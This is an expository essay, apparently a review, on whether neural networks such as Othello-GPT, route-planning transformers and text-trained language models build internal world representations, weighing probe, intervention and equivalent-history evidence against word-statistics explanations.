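In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which squares.

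Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The symbols didn't indicate which squares were neighbours, and the network was never given the board or the rules. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games.

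The top-ranked move of the network trained on random games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues left every game that opened with C5, a quarter of the game tree, out of the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on games absent from that data.

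They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time at the network's best layer, against 26.2 per cent at the same layer of the untrained network. The rules of Othello fixed the right answers in advance, and the gap between the trained and untrained networks shows that the probe couldn't have worked out the board by itself.

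These figures are for single squares, so they make the probes look better at recovering a whole board than they are. For the championship version, the lowest error rate was 9.4 per cent. If mistakes on different squares were independent, a probe with that error rate would get all 64 squares right in only about one position in 550. With an error rate of 1.7 per cent, it would get the whole board right about a third of the time.

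### Editing the board

Li and colleagues edited the board code to test whether the network used it. They adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated the edit at each later layer because the network otherwise tended to restore the original reading. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error.

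With its activations edited, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position over 1,000 positions from legal play, compared with 2.68 without the edits. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

Interventions prove little when researchers train a flexible map to produce the right outputs. But Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read squares, so it contained no information about which moves were legal. The later layers had to work out the new legal moves from the edited squares.

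The experiment also shows that the network's success depends on how well its internal board matches the actual one. The legal moves on the original and edited boards differed by about 2.7 on average, and the network followed the edited board almost perfectly. One wrong square therefore led to roughly two and a half errors when its predictions were judged against the original board.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

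Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation in the same network by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Accuracy was 99.6 per cent with these labels, compared with 75.0 per cent when the labels were black and white.

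Suppose one activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and another is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when the two activations are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe for colour with weights *p* and *q* and a constant *k* gives readings of *p* + *q* + *k* and −*p* − *q* + *k* for the two kinds of black disc, and *p* − *q* + *k* and −*p* + *q* + *k* for the two kinds of white disc. Both pairs average *k*, so no weights can put both black readings above both white ones, although the first activation alone shows whether the disc belongs to the player to move.

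A probe that recognised empty squares but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy Nanda and colleagues found when discs were labelled black or white. Their accuracy was low because of those labels, even though the model's code was clear.

But Nanda and colleagues chose the new labels after the old ones had failed, and the objection relies on this kind of freedom. If we could decide separately on each of 60 turns whether to swap "black" and "white", we could label the discs in 2<sup>60</sup>, or about a billion billion, ways. A long enough search might find a labelling to fit almost any network.

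There are two reasons not to worry about this here. First, the probe for each square had only 1,536 weights, and Nanda and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new games with nearly 60,000 positions. Second, the rules make "mine" and "yours" a natural way to describe the discs. If we swap the colour of every disc and change whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. A network that predicts legal moves therefore needs to track only whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not its colour as well.

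Further interventions support this choice of target. Nanda and colleagues could edit a square by adding a fixed vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "mine" makes a disc black on Black's turn and white on White's. The same change in the vehicle therefore always corresponds to the same change in ownership, but not to the same change in colour.

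Nanda and colleagues are more sceptical about natural features. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and they suggest that the choice may be "in the eye of the beholder". In Othello, however, both the rules and the interventions give us reason to prefer one description.

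One ambiguity remains, because rotating an Othello board 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The network's success at predicting moves therefore cannot determine whether the code researchers read as C5 stands for C5 or for F4, the opposite square. Only the researchers' decision about which symbol names which square settles this.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, treat Othello-GPT as evidence that a network trained to predict the next symbol can acquire a world model. They define a world model as a homomorphic system that captures causes. They warn that Othello is a small domain with an enormous number of examples, and that each square has its own symbol. Without such symbols, researchers would find it harder to match vehicles to parts of the target.

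*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the result by testing seven language models on Othello. It reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in finding the board layout without supervision, and strong similarities between the models' board features. These features are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, though their similarity across networks doesn't show that the networks use them.

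*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games on the same board that may differ in their starting positions, their legal moves, or how each move changes the board. The same list of moves can then produce different board positions in different games, so researchers can ask which of these rival targets a network tracks.

### One map or many local rules

The network may also predict moves without the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the 30th move, it often settled on the right legal moves before the layer where the probe first read every square correctly. But edits to the board late in the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms, only some of which use the whole board.

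The board code may come from a collection of local rules. Jennifer Lin and others (2024) found a neuron that fires after a move that traps discs and then updates the board code to change the discs' owner, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics*. Lin and others described the network as having learned a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) continues this approach with an automated search for neurons that follow simple rules about the board.

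This evidence counts against the idea that the network has one general procedure for Othello, but not against the board code, because a clerk who updates a map by following hundreds of separate instructions still has a map. The edits show that later processing uses the board code, which is what matters here.

Local rules make a network more likely to fail in unusual positions that none of its rules cover. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) designed a test for such failures in chess models, in which an opponent chooses legal moves to try to make the model predict an illegal one. This test is much more demanding than checking the model's predictions in typical games.

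The local rules also raise the question of whether the board code is a structural representation by Shea's strict definition. The later layers check particular lines of squares, so the fact that C4 is next to C5 could be built into those layers without being represented by any relation between the two squares' codes. The code would then count as a set of organised signals instead.

Some evidence suggests that the codes have a map-like arrangement. When Li and colleagues plotted their probes' weights, the points for neighbouring squares formed a distorted grid. However, the points for an untrained network formed a jumbled grid too, and nobody showed that Othello-GPT's predictions depended on the arrangement.

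*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the network appears to combine a code for each square with a code for what is on it, rather than using 64 unrelated codes. The code for "mine on C4" would then share one component with "yours on C4" and another with "mine on F6". This makes the code more systematic, but the network could still make no use of the distances between its codes for squares.

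Recent work on rule violations leaves the same gap between reading information from a model and showing that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on Othello-GPT could separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes could also distinguish moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves that only the other player could make. But Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether pushing the activations in these directions would cause such violations.

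### Histories that lead to the same state

Networks can also be tested without a probe or a map. If two lists of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move, any legal continuation of one is a legal continuation of the other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used this fact in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) to test networks in domains with finitely many states and definite rules for moving between them.

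The compression score measures whether a network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. For each pair of histories, the researchers generated up to 30 continuations that the network accepted after the first and checked whether it also accepted them after the second. The pair failed if the network rejected any of them. Two distinction scores measure whether the network correctly identifies continuations that are allowed after one history but not after another that leads to a different state.

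Long continuations matter because a network can choose legal next moves without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A network that always gave all seven columns equal probability would propose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns fill up only near the end. It would fail the distinction test because it accepts the same continuations after every history.

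The equivalent-histories test avoids much of the objection because researchers don't choose the vehicles or fit a function to the activations. If a network passes, its predictions depend on the history only through the state. But passing doesn't show that the network has a structural representation, because a network with an unrelated code for each state and a table of what can follow each state would also pass.

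The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98 out of 1, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the networks' moves with random legal ones, the random-game version still completed 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, but the championship version completed only 5 per cent. Yet probes had read about 90 per cent of squares correctly from the championship version.

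### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. Each route listed its start and destination, followed by directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

Researchers trained a linear probe to read the current intersection from each network's activations, then tested how well the networks navigated when random legal turns replaced some of the turns they predicted.

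| Training routes | Probe accuracy | Compression score | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The first network usually found the shortest route between places that were never paired in its training data, and a probe could nearly always decode its current location. But it treated equivalent histories differently and rarely recovered from detours. We would expect this if its directions depended on the route so far instead of on its location.

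The network trained on random walks handled detours much better, which suggests that success varies with how close the match is. The comparison doesn't prove this, because random walks also contain the sort of odd turns that detours produce, and the network may have done better partly because it had trained on similar turns.

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Whenever a route was impossible on the real streets, their procedure added a street that would make it possible. Even for the random-walk network, the result contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and many that would have needed flyovers. They then drew a map from valid routes with random mistakes added at the network's own error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had an incoherent map, rather than a good map that it sometimes made mistakes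 in using.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) disputes this conclusion. It argues that a map drawn from a network's outputs can't show whether the network's internal map is wrong or the mechanisms that locate and guide the network within it are failing. A driver with a perfect street map who loses count of the junctions will also describe impossible routes. The paper examines the random-walk network's internals and reports a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Its interventions indicate that the network uses this map to navigate.

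The comparison with random mistakes doesn't establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion, because a driver who has lost count makes systematic mistakes. The compression score of 0.50 is also weaker evidence against the network than it looks. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of revealing a disagreement, about half of all pairs of equivalent histories would fail at least once in 30 attempts. The network could therefore treat equivalent histories alike nearly all the time and still get this score.

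Even with a faithful map of the streets, the network still made mistakes in its routes. It could have an accurate map and use it imperfectly. The new analysis also covers only the random-walk network, so it doesn't support the same conclusion about the networks trained on shortest routes.

How much a network relies on a map seems to depend on its training. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on routes through grids. The version trained on random walks developed a coordinate system, and by its middle layers it no longer relied on the list of past directions. A version trained first to plan routes and then further trained on random walks continued to depend on the path it had taken.

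The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random walks through Manhattan but also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. The map drawn from its routes was visibly closer to the real one.

### Planetary orbits and new tasks

A network may match a target well enough for one task but not use the match for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by giving trained networks a little data about a new task and examining how they generalised.

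Their main example was a transformer trained on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in new positions. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the sun and the planet and *r* is the distance between them.

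The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and it found five different formulas. None was Newton's, and three didn't include distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

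Part of this test may have been unfair. If we double the mass of a light planet, the force on it doubles but its orbit hardly changes, so its positions reveal very little about its mass. The main clue is the slight wobble of its sun. Jupiter moves our Sun by about 0.005 times the Earth-Sun distance, while the network received positions rounded to about 0.014 times that distance. But this can't explain why a formula would leave out distance, because the force on any one planet varies with its distance from its sun.

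The network didn't need forces to predict positions. Kepler accurately described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other, so a network could do well by fitting ellipses, even if nothing inside it matched the forces. The failure is therefore evidence that the network had not learned Newton's laws, but it may still have had an internal model of orbits.

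The difference may depend on what researchers build into the network. Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which Lemos and others recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why an ordinary transformer fails to do so.

Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few examples. A network that generalises by board should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71.

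The networks trained on Othello tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This result is compatible with the score of 0.98 on equivalent histories, because that score measured how the network continued games, while the new test examined what it relied on when learning something else. The network can use its board code to make legal moves without relying on that code to learn every new task.

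### Which claims survive the objection

All these studies compared a network with a target that the researchers could specify independently. The studies differ more in their evidence that the network used the match.

| Claimed match | Relation fixed beforehand? | Does processing depend on it? | Does success vary with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT trained on random games: who owns each disc | Labels revised once, then tested on new games | Yes, shown by edits | Yes, for squares that affect legal moves |
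| Othello-GPT: similar codes for neighbouring squares | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Shortest-route network: current intersection | Yes | Not shown | Not shown; the network fails on detours |
| Random-walk network: street map | Yes | Yes, according to the 2026 interventions | Probably, but the training data also differed |
| Orbit network: Newtonian forces | Yes | No sign of it | No, since it predicts positions well without a match |

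The objection defeats the claim that the shortest-route network has a map if the only evidence is that a probe can read its location. It also defeats the argument that Othello-GPT has a map of the board because its codes are arranged like a grid, at least until someone shows that changing the arrangement changes the model's predictions.

The objection does not undermine the claim that Othello-GPT tracks who owns each disc. The rules of the game specify the target, a simple probe finds it in new games, and edits to the network's encoding of the board change the predicted moves as the rules require. The map of Manhattan in the random-walk network has similar support, though from a single analysis. A resemblance theory also requires relations among the network's internal states to match relations in the target. The studies have not shown this for either network, and the match may instead be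 between separate codes and separate facts.

The orbit network presents the opposite problem for the objection, which is that matches a network can use are much rarer than matches in general. Some relation on its activations matches Newtonian forces, because the construction guarantees one whenever there are enough activation patterns. But that match did not help the network calculate forces, even after training on 20 billion symbols.

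## Geography, time and colour in models trained on text

Othello-GPT learned from sequences of legal moves. Language models learn from text written by people, who usually describe real places and events but also repeat one another, make mistakes and invent things. Neighbouring towns often appear in the same sentences, and people who lived at the same time often appear in the same chapters. A model that captures which words occur together will therefore match the world to some extent, even if it makes no use of that match.

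In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* likewise encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, a fictional place. So when a model's activations match a map of Europe, they could represent at least two things: the places themselves, or the patterns in how people use place names.

### Colour words

Colour is a convenient test because its structure is well understood. The CIELAB colour space gives each colour three coordinates, for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. Distances in it correspond to how different the colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared this space with activations in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples.

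For the 18 most common colour words, the researchers measured how similar the colours were and how similar the models' activations for the words were. They then checked whether the two measures agreed on comparisons such as whether violet is closer to purple than to olive. The score is the share of comparisons on which the measures agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 when all the words appeared in the same set of sentences, which means the measures agreed on about 62 per cent of comparisons. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

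But fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and even a simple count of which words occur within three places of each colour word scored 0.17. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when given each colour word alone, but its average across layers in that set-up was close to zero. Yildirim and Paul call a correlation of about 0.2 "underwhelming" for a space as simple as colour, though they expected larger models to do better.

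Abdou and colleagues also trained linear maps from activations to CIELAB coordinates. BERT's best selectivity was 0.76 and fastText's was 0.72. These figures look much stronger, but the maps had a lot of freedom to fit the data. Each sample's vector was a weighted average of the vectors for the words people used for it. If 40 people called a sample "turquoise" and 11 called it "blue", its vector was 40/51 of the vector for "turquoise" plus 11/51 of the vector for "blue". These vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a linear map can normally send each of the 18 words to any point in colour space, just as a linear probe could fit invented coordinates for cities. Without the penalty that Abdou and colleagues placed on complicated maps, random vectors for the colour words would fit about as well. Their control, which shuffled the samples' coordinates, doesn't test for this, because shuffling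 also breaks the link between the samples' names and their colours.

The match was also weaker for colour words that tend to occur in fixed combinations and stronger for those that are often used as adjectives. "White" in "White House", for instance, gives little information about how white relates to other colours. We would expect this pattern if the activations reflected how the words are used, and that use was only loosely related to colour.

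### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) applied linear probes to Llama-2 and Pythia, two families of pretrained language models. Their data included the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. Probes on the largest model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates and about 84 per cent of the variation in figures' years of death, when tested on names withheld from the probes' training. For places within New York City, they accounted for only 36 per cent of the variation in coordinates.

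Gurnee and Tegmark point out that withholding names does not rule out every shortcut. Suppose a layer has one unit that is on for places in Norway, one for Italy and one for Egypt. A probe with weights of 62, 43 and 27 would give every place roughly the latitude of its country. But the latitudes would come from the probe's weights, and different weights could just as easily put Egypt north of Norway.

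Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld one country at a time from the probe's training data. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, withholding a place's country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model had learned relative positions and that the probe supplied the conversion into latitude and longitude. They accepted that a hierarchy of regional categories could produce the same result. If the model marked places as Scandinavian, for example, a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark could locate Norway roughly.

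They also found single units whose activation varied with location or date. When they set one of these units in Llama-2 to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book had appeared. The model's output therefore depends on this unit, but the unit could be tracking either dates or the words that usually accompany them, since both affect which digits are likely to come next.

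In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for chronological order without training a probe. They subtracted a model's vectors for some early texts from its vectors for some late ones, then ranked other texts by how closely their vectors pointed in the resulting direction. They report that this recovers meaningful chronological order, and that a similar method works for geography. Because a few examples determine the direction, an accidental fit is less likely than with thousands of adjustable weights. However, one of their collections was State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, which mention the wars, laws and crises of their day, so changes in vocabulary could produce the same order.

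### What simple word vectors can do

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result could come from word statistics. He ran similar probes on static word vectors, which record which other words tend to appear near a word in a large body of text and stay the same in every sentence. For a name of several words, he averaged the vectors of those words. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

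| Source of the vectors | Variation in latitude / longitude explained | Median error in location | Correlation within countries, latitude | Variation in year of death explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 54% |
| Static article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 80% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 74% |
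| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 0.36 | 82% |

The simplest vectors account for about half the variation, and the article vectors do about as well as Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on years of death. Barenholtz also looked for the words that carry the geographical information. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while those of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue". None of these words gives a location on its own, but a probe can combine many such associations to estimate one.

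Much of each score comes from recognising the country. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country would account for 96 per cent of the variation in latitude and 97 per cent in longitude. Even the largest Llama-2 reached only 91 per cent, so its score is no evidence of a map within countries. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, the probes did worse on every set of vectors than if they had given all the withheld places the same average location.

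Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mainly in sorting places into the right countries and people into the right centuries. One of his results suggests that this understates what Llama-2 contains. He removed from its activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated at 0.55 with latitude and 0.53 with longitude, higher than the original probe's. The original probe had apparently captured less of the local variation because getting the country right reduced its error more. When Barenholtz also removed what the remaining activations shared with the static word vectors, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some local geography that these word vectors lack, although richer statistics about words might still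 supply it.

A table of word vectors doesn't use its match to geography, so such a match is not enough to give Llama-2 a map. But Barenholtz's comparison of the two doesn't show that Llama-2 makes no use of its match, because two systems can contain the same structure when only one of them uses it. He leaves evidence from interventions outside the scope of the comparison.

### From countries to capitals

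Differences between word vectors can also match relations in the world. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this with a model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes that determine which other words it occurs with.

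Suppose a capital's name is four times as likely as its country's name to occur near "embassy". The logarithm of that likelihood is then higher by log 4 for "Paris" than for "France", and for "Warsaw" than for "Poland". If the vectors record such logarithms, the step from country to capital is the same in both cases. The paper notes that such analogies persist even if all the word pairs in the relation are missing from the text, so the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" could have the right size and direction even if the two names never occurred together.

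A language model, unlike a table, can take this step. Williams describes a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, who gave models the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other prompts, "China" became "Beijing" and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". Often the right city only moved up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37 per cent of cases the vector had no effect.

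Williams speculates that a model might compute the step from "France" to "Paris" and then apply it to "Poland". The evidence is relevant to resemblance theories even if he is wrong. Adding a fixed vector to the activation for "Poland" produces "Warsaw" only if later layers treat the resulting point as Warsaw's. The answer therefore seems to depend on how the points for countries and capitals lie relative to each other, not just on each point separately. But a relation between two words would explain the answer as well as the relation between a country and its seat of government.

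### Moving a city's decoded location

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried changing how well a model's activations matched the world. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo models, each with fewer than two billion parameters. They then used a probe to push the activations for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from a pattern the probe would read as the correct coordinates, and tested how often the model named the right country.

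Accuracy rose when Chen and colleagues improved the coordinates and fell when they made them worse. Williams reports that the fall was large and the rise much smaller, and Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to the model already being close to its best. The fall could just mean that they had damaged the activations. The rise is better evidence, since arbitrary damage would be unlikely to make a model more accurate.

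Chen and colleagues conclude that the models learn and use an internal model of space, but their intervention does not separate space from word statistics. Pushing Tokyo's activations towards its true coordinates probably also pushes them towards those of Osaka and Kyoto, whose names often occur near "Japan". Either the closer match to geography or the closer match to word statistics could explain why the model then names Japan more often. The initial match to geography was also weak. Chen and colleagues compared distances between countries with distances between activations, found an average score of about 0.21 on the scale that Abdou and colleagues used for colours, and described the results as "not highly robust or conclusive".

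### Søgaard and the octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It may send a plausible reply about coconuts, but it cannot connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts.

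According to Williams, Anders Søgaard has appealed to structural correspondences to answer the octopus argument and to attribute representations of the world to language models. The octopus example is convincing if only causal contact can connect a word with an object, but shared structure offers another connection. If the octopus's states for "coconut", "palm" and "beach" are related in the way that coconuts, palms and beaches are, they might stand for those things even though the octopus has never seen them.

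Williams objects that a match between a model's activations and the world does not by itself show that the model represents the world. The match may be a coincidence, or it may exist only because the activations match the statistics of language, which happen to match the world. The results for fastText and static word vectors make the second possibility a serious one. Williams thinks the match could count as representation if the model exploits it, and that training only on text does not rule this out, since a match with real places might help a model predict what people will write about them. The version published in *Mind & Language* stresses that this conclusion requires eliminating "more deflationary" alternatives.

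### Tightening one match at a time

Williams's test changes the two matches independently. We adjust the arrangement of a model's activations to match the world more closely and measure how much the model improves. Then we adjust the original arrangement to match the word statistics more closely and compare the results. If the model relies on a match with the world, the first change should help more at some layer, and loosening that match should do more harm than loosening the match with the word statistics.

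The two changes would be the same for France and Poland, because Paris and Warsaw are the capitals and probably also the cities that people mention most often with those countries. The test needs countries whose capital is not the city mentioned most often with them. Williams suggests Australia and Nigeria, whose names probably occur more often with Sydney and Lagos than with Canberra and Abuja.

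Suppose a model's later layers find a city by adding a fixed vector to a country's activation and choosing the nearest city. We can move the activation for "Australia" so that this step produces Canberra, which improves the match with the world, or Sydney, which improves the match with how often the names occur together. Suppose also that in 100 sentences of a new text, the next word is an Australian city. It is "Canberra" in 20 sentences about the capital and "Sydney" in 80 about flights and concerts. If the model uses this step in all 100 sentences, the Canberra change gives 20 correct predictions and the Sydney change gives 80. If the model uses it only in sentences about capitals, the Canberra change gives 20 correct predictions out of 20 and the Sydney change gives none.

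The second outcome would show that the model isn't relying on how often two names occur together, but not that it relies on a match with the world. Most people who write "the capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", so a model that tracked only what follows such phrases would also do better with Canberra. These more detailed statistics are a much stronger rival explanation than simple co-occurrence. They agree with the world except where most writers are mistaken or out of date, so the test would have to use those cases.

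None of these studies varied the match with the world and the match with word statistics separately. Chen and colleagues varied the match with real locations but did not compare it with a match to word statistics. Merullo and colleagues showed that a vector affects the answer but did not test which match explains the model's success. It is therefore unproven that any text-trained model relies on a match with colours, places or dates in the world rather than on how people write about them.

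### Which answers count as successes

To run the test, we also have to decide what counts as an improvement. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people hear about it. Without retraining, a model continues to output "Warsaw", and most writers continue to write it too. That output is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word.

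Following Shea, Williams derives a system's task from the history that shaped its behaviour. In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, a model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model according to what came next. If a false sentence is the most likely continuation, this process favours the false sentence. Many models then receive further training on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the model. If these people prefer true answers, this stage favours answers because they seem true, not just because they are common.

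By this standard, Chen and colleagues used the wrong measure of success. Their two models were only pre-trained, so Williams thinks the test should have been whether the interventions led to more probable words, not whether the models named the right countries. But a model's overall task does not determine which match it uses in its intermediate steps. For example, a pre-trained model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then introduce errors.

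In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) make a stronger case that language models represent the world. They rely mainly on information and function, and little on shared structure. In their view, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can refer to it because they have learned about it from others.

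For the second condition, they distinguish a model's immediate function of predicting words from further functions that prediction may serve. Suppose judges rank pairs of answers solely by how true they are, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. On their account, the training selects internal states for helping the model give true answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking facts. The model can still get facts wrong, just as a heart can fail to pump.

 

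The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that training on human preferences is a relatively marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model refers to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a procedure can add little to a model's abilities and still change what counts as a right or wrong answer.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a more serious doubt. It argues that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that further training shifts them towards representing human beliefs rather than the world. In Williams's example, judges who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw".

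If a teacher marks a geography test from an answer sheet that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, pupils who write "Sydney" get the mark. The answer sheet explains all the marks, including the few that the facts don't. Similarly, judges' beliefs explain every reward they give a model, while the truth explains only the rewards given where the judges were right. If history determines the task, this favours the ICML paper. But if a model gave drivers directions and was rewarded only when they arrived, the reward would depend on the streets rather than on anyone's beliefs about them.

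Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training alone can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, at least in limited domains. There are many ways to write that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and a model can save space by storing the fact once instead of every sentence. They cite Othello-GPT's board code as an example, but in Othello the rules determine which moves appear in the data. In ordinary text, a model could save just as much space by storing what people generally believe about Poland. Yildirim and Paul note that there are many ways to compress a body of text, and only some would recover the processes that produced it.

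In 2023, they also asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", which describe the same physical situation, it was wrong eight times. This is a single pair of questions and an old model, but a system that relied on a match with the physical situation should have answered both in the same way.

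The appeal to history has an odd consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. Suppose one model goes through both stages of training, and another happens to reach the same parameters through pre-training alone. On their view, states that got their function from human preferences in the first model refer to the world, but the same states in the second model do not. Yet the two models have the same activations, match the same structures and give the same answers. Williams's interventions would also change those answers in the same way, but the same change could count as an improvement in one model and not in the other.
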